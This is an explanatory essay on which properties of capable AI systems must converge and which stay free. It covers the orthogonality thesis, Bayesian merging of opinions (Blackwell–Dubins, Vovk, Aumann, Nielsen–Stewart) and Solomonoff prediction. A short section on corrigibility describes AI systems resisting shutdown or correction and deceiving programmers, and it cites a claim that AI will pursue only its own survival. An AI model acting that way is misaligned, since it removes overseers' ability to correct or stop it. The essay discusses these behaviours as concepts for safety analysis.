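# Which AI properties must converge with capability and which remain free to vary

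## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can differ in what they believe, what they aim at and whom they obey. Some of these differences must shrink as the systems become more capable, while others can remain at any level of capability. Philosophers and probability theorists worked on parts of this problem long before capable machines existed, and researchers can now test some of the answers on AI models.

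Suppose, for example, that two weather forecasting systems receive the same readings every evening, and each gives a probability of rain for the next day. If both forecast nearly as well as the readings allow, their probabilities must be close. If one keeps giving 60% on days when the other gives 10%, the record of wet and dry days will eventually show that at least one of them forecasts poorly. But no such record can settle what to do about the rain. When both give 60%, one may recommend taking an umbrella and the other may recommend leaving it at home, without either being mistaken.

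The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the arithmetic for a case like this. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher the more the agent wants that outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and adds up the results. Here are two utility functions, both combined with a 0.6 probability of rain:

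| | Wet | Dry, carrying umbrella | Dry, hands free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| System B | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

System A does better by taking the umbrella and system B by leaving it, even though they agree about the weather and rank the three outcomes in the same order. They differ in how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. For A, getting soaked is as bad as having free hands is good, while for B it is only half as bad. A utility function therefore includes the strength of preferences as well as their order, and two agents with the same ranking can choose differently because of it.

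The question is which other properties of a capable system must converge with capability, like the forecast, and which remain free to vary, like the choice about the umbrella. Honesty, obedience and willingness to be switched off matter most for safety, and it is not obvious which group any of them belongs to.

### Competence and disposition

Competence, or capability, is success at predicting observations and at achieving a wide range of assigned tasks. This is close to the definition in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts that definition among the closest to a consensus in the field. Legg and Hutter also point out that the intelligence of an agent with no objective would have no observable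 consequences, so measuring intelligence requires goals. In a test of competence, the examiner supplies them. The score therefore measures how well a system pursues the goals it is given, not which goals it would pursue if given none.

Competence also requires less than rationality as some philosophers understand it. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains as most people do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) takes no side on that. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and the man could have plenty of it. This narrower definition suits the present question because, if competence included good aims, competent systems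 would have good aims by definition, and that would not help anyone predict what a powerful machine will do.

A disposition is a stable tendency to believe, want or do something in given circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the example of a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck. The glass has this disposition even if nobody ever strikes it. On a common view, which some philosophers dispute, it keeps the disposition even inside packing material that would stop it from breaking. Similarly, an AI model may be disposed to lie under a kind of pressure that no tester has yet applied, and a filter that catches its harmful answers may leave the underlying tendency unchanged.

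In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty in language models, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction between "capabilities" and "propensities". They warn that the two are easy to confuse in practice, since a model may score better on a test of truth-telling because it knows more, without being any more honest.

### Prior and posterior

Beliefs come in degrees, which one can write as probabilities. A reasoner's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking in some evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard rule for updating the prior to the posterior in two main steps. The reasoner sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to 1.

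Say a system starts with these probabilities for tomorrow: 0.3 for dark clouds at dawn and then rain, 0.2 for dark clouds and no rain, 0.1 for a clear dawn and then rain, and 0.4 for a clear dawn and no rain. Its prior for rain is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the system sees dark clouds at dawn, the two clear-dawn probabilities drop to zero, the other two double, and the posterior for rain is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

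A system that had started with 0.1 for clouds and rain and 0.4 for clouds and no rain would have reached 0.2 from the same clouds by the same rule, because the rule doesn't determine the starting probabilities. Nor does it determine whether evidence raises or lowers a probability. After a hundred black ravens, some coherent priors make it more probable that the next raven will be black, and others make it less probable. Subjective Bayesians accept every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require, for instance, that a reasoner spread its probability evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to. Mathematicians have proved that under certain conditions, shared evidence reduces the disagreement that comes from different priors. This is why the two weather forecasters, who have years of readings, may disagree less than two reasoners who have just started.

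### Three verdicts

A property can stand in one of three relations to competence.

A property is *fixed by competence* if any system above some level of competence must have it. For example, a taxi driver who can take any passenger anywhere in a city without directions has to know how the streets connect.

A property is *favoured by competence* if more competent systems tend to have it, though someone could build a competent system without it. Good taxi drivers tend to keep fuel in the tank because it helps them reach nearly every destination. A good driver could habitually let the tank get close to empty and plan well enough never to run out, but that would be unusual.

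A property is *left free* if equally competent systems can differ in it. For example, two drivers who know the streets equally well can go to different places on their days off.

Each verdict needs different evidence. One highly competent system without the property refutes the claim that competence fixes it, but barely weakens the claim that competence favours it, which is about a tendency and needs a count over many systems. Showing that competence leaves a property free requires two equally competent systems that differ in it, or a convincing method for building them. Finding that most competent systems share the property does not refute this last claim, because equally competent systems can still differ in it.

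### Three scopes

Each verdict also needs a scope, which may be all possible minds, the minds that current training methods tend to produce, or existing models.

Existing models are a small sample of what training could produce, which is itself a small part of what is possible. So if every capable mind must have some property, capable existing models have it too. But the fact that a capable mind could lack a property tells us very little about how often a company training a language model will produce one that lacks it. People arguing about AI risk easily confuse claims about what is possible, what is likely, what exists today and what must be true of any capable AI. They go from "a capable AI could want anything" to "a capable AI will probably want something terrible", or from "today's chatbots are polite" to "intelligence makes an AI polite".

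A trivial property shows how much the scopes can differ. A mind at any level of competence need not favour a particular number between 1 and 50, and a programmer could write a system that favours 31 or has no favourite. Yet in 2025, when Muhd Faraaz, a researcher at the consulting firm Capco, asked seven AI applications to pick a number in that range, six chose 27. Ukrainska Pravda's *AI has a favorite number, and it's not 42*, which relays a report by The Register, lists models from four companies among those that chose it: ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4. It attributes the shared preference to patterns in their training data.

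Competence doesn't seem to drive it either, since models are bad at the task of drawing random numbers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* tested 11 models on producing numbers that follow a stated statistical distribution. When each model had to produce them in 1,000 separate requests, 10 of the 11 failed on every distribution. A property can be nearly uniform among existing models even though it is a defect and is free to vary among possible minds.

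Uniformity is harder to measure in open-ended answers than in numerical ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to open-ended requests and found that the most similar answers to a request often came from several different models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, which is an undemanding standard because any two answers to the same request will resemble each other to some degree. They found that even among pairs of answers that express different ideas, 20% to 32% pass the similarity score of 0.8 that the original study used as its threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs pass it two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains, but a good deal less than the raw figures suggest.

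### The orthogonality thesis and its opposite

The best-known claim about competence and goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Possible exceptions include a very simple system, which may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, so giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal could still be hard in practice.

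In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, an arbitrarily intelligent agent pursuing that goal is possible. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not such a goal. Not every design has to suit every goal. The strong form is that such an agent need not be complicated, inefficient or twisted: "the agent is as tractable as the goal".

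Yudkowsky explains the strong form by imagining aliens who credibly offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many. According to the strong form, an agent that simply wanted paperclips could be at least as good at making them as those people. The strong form would be false if, say, the agent could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot that kept it from seeing how pointless they are and made it less intelligent.

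Under the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, final goals can vary freely among possible minds at any level of competence. The strong form adds that pursuing a particular goal involves no extra difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. Neither form predicts which goals training will produce.

The opposite claim is that sufficiently intelligent agents would all converge on the same final goals. Yudkowsky calls claims of this kind "inevitablist". His two examples are that any AI, however people build it, will come to pursue only its own survival, and that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect, find the goal stupid and embrace the good of all sapient life. Convergence contradicts even the weak form if it is meant to hold for every possible mind, but not if it only describes what usually happens, since rare exceptions could still exist.

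Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both the strong form and convergence. She holds that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones. The dispute continues, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic.

### Deference, honesty, obedience and corrigibility

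Four dispositions that people want from AI systems are easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital's AI system calculates that a patient needs 40 milligrams of a drug, but the doctor orders 60.

To defer is to replace one's own judgement with someone else's because one expects theirs to be better. The system defers if considering the doctor's record leads it to expect that 60 is the right dose. *Deference done better* defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions instead of one's own.

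Obedience is doing as instructed even when one thinks something else would be better. The obedient system enters 60, though it may still expect 40 to work better.

Honesty is asserting only what one believes. If the doctor asks which dose the system expects to work best, and it still believes 40 is best, the honest answer is 40, even if that belief is wrong. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it, and they count a false belief as only an inaccuracy.

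Corrigibility is accepting correction, retraining and shutdown without resisting or evading them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum conditions. The system must tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates. Hudson (2025) applies the word to goals instead of agents, calling a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals.

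Corrigibility requires less than obedience. The hospital's system could refuse to enter 60, tell the doctor why, and still be corrigible if it did nothing to stop the hospital from switching it off. *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, says that accepting oversight "does not mean blind obedience", even towards Anthropic. It means not actively undermining people with the proper authority when they act as a check on the system, for example by telling it to stop.

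## When shared evidence forces beliefs to agree

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem on how shared evidence removes disagreement. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes it in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data." The exact statement depends on what counts as too opinionated and as agreement.

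### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Two reasoners, P and Q, watch the same endless sequence of observations, such as coin flips or daily weather. Each starts with a prior over all possible sequences and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. P(A) and Q(A) are the probabilities they give to an event A, which can concern a single observation, such as heads on the third flip, or the entire sequence, such as heads coming up infinitely often.

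Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if Q(A) = 0 for every event A with P(A) = 0. In other words, any event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. The two probabilities can still be very different, since an event that is nearly certain under Q may have a probability of one in a million under P.

The *total variation distance* between them is the largest gap |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. It is 0 if they agree about everything, and 1 if one of them is certain of something that the other rules out. Let dₙ be the distance between their forecasts of everything still to come after n observations. The theorem is then:

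If Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1.

This agreement is strong because the distance covers every event. Once dₙ is below 0.01, the probabilities they assign to any claim about future observations, however far off, differ by less than one percentage point.

"With Q-probability 1" means that an agent with beliefs Q is certain in advance that the forecasts will converge. An agent with beliefs P can be certain of it too if absolute continuity holds in both directions, meaning that P and Q assign probability zero to the same events.

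*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes a second way to read the theorem, in which Q is the process that really generates the data. The theorem is then about learning: a reasoner who has not ruled out the truth will eventually forecast about as well as someone who knows it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this reading to AI agents that start with a weighted mixture of possible environments. Pomatto and colleagues also show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. The theorem can also fail for reasoners whose probabilities add up over finitely many alternatives but not over infinitely many.

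### Why the forecasts come together

The proof tracks the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is the probability of the first n observations under Q divided by their probability under P.

Suppose P gives the next flip a 0.5 chance of heads and Q gives it 0.8. Heads would multiply the ratio by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and tails would multiply it by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Under P, these are equally likely and average to 1, so the ratio's expected value after the flip equals its current value. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*. A gambler's wealth is another example, if all the bets are fair.

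A martingale that never goes below zero must converge to a limit, Z∞. If it kept swinging between a low value and a high one, a gambler could buy low and sell high forever, which is impossible when every bet is fair.

Different futures would lead the ratio to different limits. Given the data so far, Q's probability for a future is P's probability multiplied by Z∞/Zₙ, where Z∞ is the limit that this future would produce. If that factor is close to 1 for nearly all futures, the two forecasts nearly coincide. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, derives the exact relation:

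dₙ = (P's expectation of |Z∞ − Zₙ| given the first n observations) / (2Zₙ)

The distance between the forecasts therefore depends on how far the ratio still has to move, divided by its present size. As the ratio settles, the numerator goes to zero, but the denominator does not, because Q gives probability zero to the sequences on which the ratio goes to zero. To handle rare futures with an enormous ratio, the proof first caps the ratio at a large number and then raises the cap. Without absolute continuity, Q could give some probability to sequences on which the ratio grows without limit, and the formula would not account for them.

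The distance need not shrink at every step. QuantEcon has an example with five possibilities, which could be suspects in a theft. P gives each suspect 0.2. Q gives the first suspect 0, the next three 0.2 each and the fifth 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. A witness then reveals only whether the thief is one of the first two or one of the last three. If it is one of the first two, P is split evenly between them while Q puts all its probability on the second, and the distance rises to 0.5. Otherwise it falls to 1/6. Q gives these two cases probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so the expected distance under Q rises from 0.2 to 0.233, even though learning who the thief is would reduce it to zero.

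### Two people and a coin

Suppose two people watch flips of a coin, and neither knows its bias, the chance of heads on each flip. One is a pessimist about heads, with the prior Beta(1, 8), and the other is an optimist, with Beta(8, 1). For forecasting, a Beta(a, b) prior works as if the person had already seen a heads and b tails. After k heads in n flips, the forecast chance of heads on the next flip is (a + k) / (a + b + n).

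The pessimist therefore starts at 1/9, or about 0.11, and the optimist at 8/9, or about 0.89. After n flips with k heads, their forecasts are (1 + k) / (n + 9) and (8 + k) / (n + 9), which are also their posterior means for the bias. The gap between them is 7 / (n + 9), regardless of k.

QuantEcon simulated 600 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.65. By the end, the forecasts for the next flip differed by only 7/609, or 0.011, but the total variation distance between the forecasts for all future flips was still 0.23.

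The difference comes from events about the long run, such as the share of heads eventually settling above 0.641. After the 600 flips, the pessimist's posterior for the bias is centred on 0.635 and the optimist's on 0.647. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.019, so the centres are more than half a standard deviation apart. The pessimist therefore gives this event a probability of about 0.39, and the optimist gives it about 0.62.

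QuantEcon also calculated the average distance over all possible runs of the same coin:

| Flips | Gap in forecasts for the next flip | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.778 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

For large n, the gap for the next flip shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The total variation distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many flips.

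How quickly beliefs converge also depends on how improbable the truth seemed to each person at the start. In another simulation, QuantEcon drew 80 coins from the pessimist's prior and flipped each one 2,000 times. The average distance was still 0.30 after those flips. The five coins with the slowest convergence had a bias below 0.004, which the optimist had considered extremely unlikely.

### A coin with one fixed bias

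The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to the coin with a bias of 0.65. Its guarantee allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. The pessimist and the optimist both spread their probability smoothly over all biases between 0 and 1, so each gives probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.65. A coin with that bias will almost surely produce a sequence in which the share of heads tends to 0.65. Both people give probability zero to the set of all such sequences, so any of them could be an exception. The theorem does cover the 80 coins, because QuantEcon drew their biases at random from one of the priors.

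A different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, covers the fixed coin. If the bias is p, both people's posteriors approach the same normal curve, with mean k/n and variance p(1 − p)/n, so they also approach each other.

A third person knows that the bias is exactly 0.65, and so is certain that the share of heads will tend to 0.65. The other two always give that exact value probability zero, so the total variation distance between the third person's beliefs and either of theirs stays at 1 forever. Yet their forecasts for the next flip, or for the next thousand, converge. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer call convergence over every fixed number of future observations *weak merging*, and convergence over the entire future *strong merging*. Weak merging matters more for competence, since any test of a forecaster ends after finitely many observations.

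The theorem also applies if a prior gives positive probability to the exact truth. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) considers a reasoner with a finite list of possible models, one of which is correct. The reasoner's forecasts approach the true probabilities exponentially fast.

### What a bad prior can cost

Blackwell and Dubins proved that the distance goes to zero but did not show how fast. If the prior gives the true process positive weight c, a short calculation proves that the total error is bounded.

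Logarithmic loss, or log loss, measures the error of a forecast. If a reasoner gave probability p to what then happened, the loss is log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and 1/8 gives a loss of 3. The probabilities of successive observations multiply to give P(x), the probability of the whole sequence x observed so far, so the losses add up to log₂(1/P(x)).

Say the prior P is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, and the true process T has weight c. The probability P(x) is then c × T(x) plus whatever the other hypotheses contribute, which is never negative. So:

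P(x) ≥ c × T(x)

log₂(1/P(x)) ≤ log₂(1/T(x)) + log₂(1/c)

The left side of the second line is the reasoner's total loss, and log₂(1/T(x)) is the loss of someone who knew the true process from the start. The reasoner therefore loses at most log₂(1/c) bits more than that person, however long the sequence gets. With a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the extra loss is at most 20 bits.

The calculation works even if T is not the truth. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) states it for any forecasting method in the mixture and any sequence of observations. A reasoner that gives a rival's method a weight of 2⁻²⁰ will never fall more than 20 bits behind the rival.

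A limit on total excess loss also limits how often a forecast can be far off. At each step, the expected excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast, which is never negative. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that these per-step losses add up to the expected total. By Pinsker's inequality, if the total variation distance for the next observation is ε, the expected excess loss at that step is at least 2.88ε² bits. An error of 0.1 therefore adds at least 0.0288 bits, so a reasoner with an expected total of 20 bits can be off by 0.1 or more at fewer than 700 steps on average.

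This gives a rate at which beliefs merge. Suppose a second reasoner gives the true process a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. That reasoner is then off by 0.1 or more at fewer than 350 steps on average. Both reasoners are therefore within 0.1 of the truth, and so within 0.2 of each other, at all but an average of fewer than 1,050 steps.

The bound does not determine when those steps will come, so they could come after a million good forecasts if the process changes its behaviour then. The pessimist and the optimist do not benefit from the bound, because they give every exact bias zero weight. Their total excess loss keeps growing, but slowly enough that the average per flip goes to zero.

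### Solomonoff prediction

To use this bound, a reasoner must choose which hypotheses to include and how much weight to give each. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed including every process that a computer program can describe, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. If the shortest program for a process is K bits long, its weight is about 2⁻ᴷ, so the total excess loss from learning it is at most about K bits. Since this limit does not grow with the number of observations, the average excess loss per observation tends to zero, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains.

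These processes can be random, and they include a coin with a bias of exactly 0.65, because a short program can specify that number. Unlike the pessimist and the optimist, a Solomonoff predictor gives this coin a positive weight. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that on a long enough sequence, the predictor's forecasts are close to the true probabilities at all but a small fraction of steps.

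A program's length depends on the programming language, and no language is uniquely correct. If a 500-bit program can translate one language into another, switching to the other changes the bound by at most about 500 bits. On data from any computable process, predictors that use different languages will almost surely converge to the truth, and so to each other. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are some sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

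A bigger problem is that no computer can run Solomonoff prediction exactly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that shows why. For any program that forecasts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run the first and always output a bit to which the first gave a probability of 0.5 or less. The resulting sequence follows a definite rule, yet the first program loses at least 1 bit at every step. So no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce. Real forecasters have to work with a smaller set of hypotheses, and the log₂(1/c) bound still holds for anything in that set.

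Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff prediction justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, although people often think it does. The proof requires every hypothesis to have some positive weight, but it doesn't require simpler ones to have more. Simplicity does affect the size of the bound for each hypothesis. A reasoner could give more weight to some complicated processes and learn those faster, but it would then learn others more slowly.

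### Betting against the forecasters

The results so far depend on what a reasoner's prior contains. A trained AI model usually has no explicit prior to inspect, and it may not update by the standard rule. When applied to two reasoners, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also describes only what one of them believes will happen. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, Vovk (2024) proves a version that avoids these limitations by testing the forecasts against what actually happens.

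In Vovk's setting, two forecasters repeatedly announce probabilities for the whole future. A third player, Sceptic, treats the probabilities as prices. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6, Sceptic can buy or sell a ticket for 0.6 units that pays 1 unit if it rains. Sceptic starts with 1 unit of play money against each forecaster and must never go into debt. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 is at most 1 in 100. So if Sceptic makes a large fortune against a forecaster, that is evidence that the forecaster's probabilities are wrong.

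Vovk proved that Sceptic has a strategy that always leads to at least one of three results: the total variation distance between the forecasts goes to zero, Sceptic's money against the first forecaster grows without limit, or Sceptic's money against the second does.

The strategy is to bet against each forecaster on whatever the other considers more likely. Suppose forecaster I gives rain 60% and forecaster II gives it 10%. For each outcome, multiply the two forecasters' probabilities and take the square root, then add up the results: √(0.6 × 0.1) + √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.845. Call this sum H. It is below 1 whenever the forecasts differ. Sceptic chooses the stakes against forecaster I so that each outcome multiplies the money by √(II's probability / I's probability) / H, and does the reverse against forecaster II:

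| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Money against forecaster I (60%) | × 0.483 | × 1.775 |
| Money against forecaster II (10%) | × 2.899 | × 0.789 |
| Product of the two | × 1.40 | × 1.40 |

The product of the two fortunes grows by 40% each day, whatever the weather. After 30 days it is over 24,000, so at least one of the fortunes must be over 150. In this way, a record of wet and dry days shows that at least one of two conflicting forecasters is doing badly.

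For forecasts of the next observation, Vovk gives an explicit bound. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the total variation distances between the two forecasts at each step. Sceptic can then ensure that:

ln(money against I) + ln(money against II) ≥ d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²

If neither fortune ever exceeds 100, the left side stays below 2 × ln 100, or about 9.2. The forecasters can then differ by 0.1 or more on at most 921 occasions, and by 0.5 or more on at most 36. Vovk gives no comparable numbers for forecasts of the entire future, because his result for those describes only the limit.

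This version connects agreement directly to competence. It requires only that a forecaster keep forecasting well enough to avoid heavy losses, whatever its prior, how it reasons or how it was built.

This standard is demanding because Sceptic sees both forecasts. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is right on average. But if a rival with satellite images correctly says 90% on some days and 10% on others, Sceptic can use the rival's forecasts to keep winning bets against the first forecaster indefinitely. To avoid these losses, a forecaster has to account for any pattern that its rival can exploit.

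Some forecasters may also try to game a test. Pomatto and colleagues consider an expert who announces probabilities for the whole future once, at the start. If the expert may announce any opinion that fits a standard set of axioms for rational preference, an ignorant expert can choose among opinions at random and very probably pass any test that an honest, informed expert would expect to pass. If the tester accepts only opinions that obey the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, meaning that shared data would bring them together, some test can expose an ignorant expert, whatever strategy the expert uses. In this setting, testers can catch ignorant experts only if they impose this restriction.

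### Different information, same prior

The forecaster with satellite images had information that the other lacked. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem applies to two people who have different information but started with the same prior. If their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, both know that they both know them, and so on.

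For example, say a machine has one of four equally likely faults, and faults 1 and 4 are expensive to repair. Mechanic A has a test that shows only whether the fault is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. Mechanic B has a test that shows only whether the fault is 4. The actual fault is 1. A thinks the chance of an expensive repair is 1/2, because the fault could be 1 or 2. B thinks it is 1/3, because the fault could be 1, 2 or 3.

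B's statement rules out fault 4, which A had already ruled out, so A still says 1/2. If the fault were 3, A would now be certain of a cheap repair, so B rules out fault 3 and also moves to 1/2. The mechanics now agree, although neither has told the other any test results or knows what the fault is.

The proof works by averaging. If A's posterior is the same in every situation that the mechanics' common knowledge leaves open, then it equals the event's probability under the shared prior, given that one of those situations holds. The same is true of B's posterior, so the two posteriors are equal.

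*Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion in online discussions, presents the theorems of Aumann and of Blackwell and Dubins as the basis for a Bayesian account of rational agreement. Aumann's theorem is less useful for working out which beliefs capable systems must share, because it assumes a common prior, and two systems from different developers have no reason to have one. Researchers have since looked for ways to drop that assumption. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) studies learners who exchange predictions but know nothing in advance about how the data arise.

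### What has to agree

If two systems predict the same stream of observations well enough that Sceptic cannot make much money betting against either, then, given the data actually seen, they must give nearly the same probabilities for the next observation on all but a limited number of occasions. This holds for all possible minds, because Vovk's theorem makes no assumptions about how a forecaster works.

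The systems can still explain the same data differently. One weather service may simulate the movement of air masses while another looks up past days with similar readings, and both may forecast a 60% chance of rain. The systems can also disagree about situations the data don't cover. Even if the total variation distance between two forecasters' predictions is only 0.01, they can disagree completely about what would follow an event that both give a probability below 0.01.

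## When rational believers can stay apart

Two reasoners can see the same data, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree forever. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart reject the optimistic thesis that "rational agents who learn the same evidence resolve disagreements". Agreement can fail for several reasons, and greater competence removes only some of them. This section covers only disagreements about what is true, although evidence does not determine goals either.

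### Priors that rule out different things

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes absolute continuity, so it does not apply when one reasoner gives zero probability to something that the other considers possible. Suppose Ben is certain that a coin is fair, while Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that it is fair and a 30% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time. If the coin is fair, the flips will convince Ana, and the two will agree. If it is biased, Ana will become nearly certain of the bias while Ben keeps forecasting a 50% chance of heads, because no number of flips can raise a probability of zero.

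Nielsen and Stewart proved that, in general, these are the only two outcomes. Any prior P splits into a part Pᵃ that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part Pˢ that is certain of something Q rules out:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

Suppose that Q gives positive probability to every finite record to which P gives positive probability, and that the data eventually settle every question to which P and Q assign probabilities. Then P gives probability δ to the total variation distance between them going to 0, and probability 1 − δ to its going to 1. P therefore gives probability 0 to the distance settling at an intermediate value such as 0.6, or oscillating forever. Nielsen and Stewart call this the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law.

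For Ana, δ is 0.7, so she sees a 30% chance of permanent disagreement. Ben is certain they will agree, because Ana's prior allows everything his does.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use bets to explain why lasting disagreement of this kind requires zero probabilities. Once Ana is convinced of the bias, Ben can offer to pay her $9 for every heads if she pays him $11 for every tails. Ana expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = $1 per flip, and Ben expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1 per flip. Over an endless series of flips, each is certain of winning an average of $1 per flip, an outcome to which the other assigns zero probability.

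A long record of flips will show who is wrong. If the coin is biased, Ben loses about $1,000 over 1,000 flips. A competent forecaster does not keep losing like this, so Ana and Ben will stop disagreeing if both are competent.

It does not remove every disagreement that the law counts as polarization. The person certain that a coin's bias is exactly 0.65 never agrees with the pessimist and the optimist about the exact value that the share of heads approaches, and no finite record reveals that value.

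### How typical is agreement?

Nielsen and Stewart see no good basis for rescuing agreement by making absolute continuity a requirement of rationality. We would have to specify whose prior everyone else's should be continuous with, and when there are infinitely many possible sequences, no single prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under some other prior. Absolute continuity also doesn't measure how close two people's probabilities are. It fails if one person gives an event a probability of 0.000001 and the other gives it 0, but it can hold if they give it 0.99 and 0.01.

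In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, Miller and Sanchirico (1997) studied priors chosen at random. A prior over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s amounts to a forecast of the next digit after each possible record so far. The axioms of probability do not require the forecasts after different records to be related. In one of their examples, a separate toss of a fair coin sets each forecast probability of a 1 to either 1/3 or 2/3. Two people with priors chosen this way will keep disagreeing about half the time, however many digits they see.

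Miller and Sanchirico proved that, for a wide range of ways to pick two people's priors independently, the chance that their forecasts for the next digit will converge is zero. Each person is also almost surely certain of something that the other rules out. The proof needs the population of priors to meet one of two conditions. Either different people's forecasts must not bunch around particular values as the record grows, or they must keep varying and become nearly independent over time.

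These conditions exclude populations in which everybody learns. If people start with different Beta priors, as the pessimist and the optimist do, their forecasts converge on the observed share of heads, so neither condition holds. In both of Miller and Sanchirico's examples, nobody learns. In the second, each person is certain of one fixed bias.

The people with coin-toss forecasts would also do badly in Vovk's betting game. Their forecasts differ by 1/3 on about half of the digits. After 83 disagreements, or about 166 digits, Sceptic has more than 100 units against at least one of them. So agreement may be rare among all possible priors but not among those of competent forecasters. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that learning needs substantive assumptions beyond rationality.

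Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* identifies one such assumption for reasoners whose priors a computer can calculate. Roughly, a sequence is random relative to a prior if it passes every test a program could run for the statistical laws the prior implies. For Ben, one of those laws is that the share of heads tends to 1/2. If every sequence that is random relative to one reasoner's prior is also random relative to the other's, the first reasoner can be certain their opinions will merge. The result holds for nearly all the main definitions of randomness. Such reasoners may differ about what comes next, but they share assumptions about which long-run regularities to expect.

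### Certainty about one's own success

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, the philosopher Gordon Belot uses the convergence theorems to argue against Bayesianism. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) The theorems imply that a Bayesian must be certain in advance that enough evidence will lead them to the truth. Belot considers this certainty arrogant and objects to a theory of rationality that requires it.

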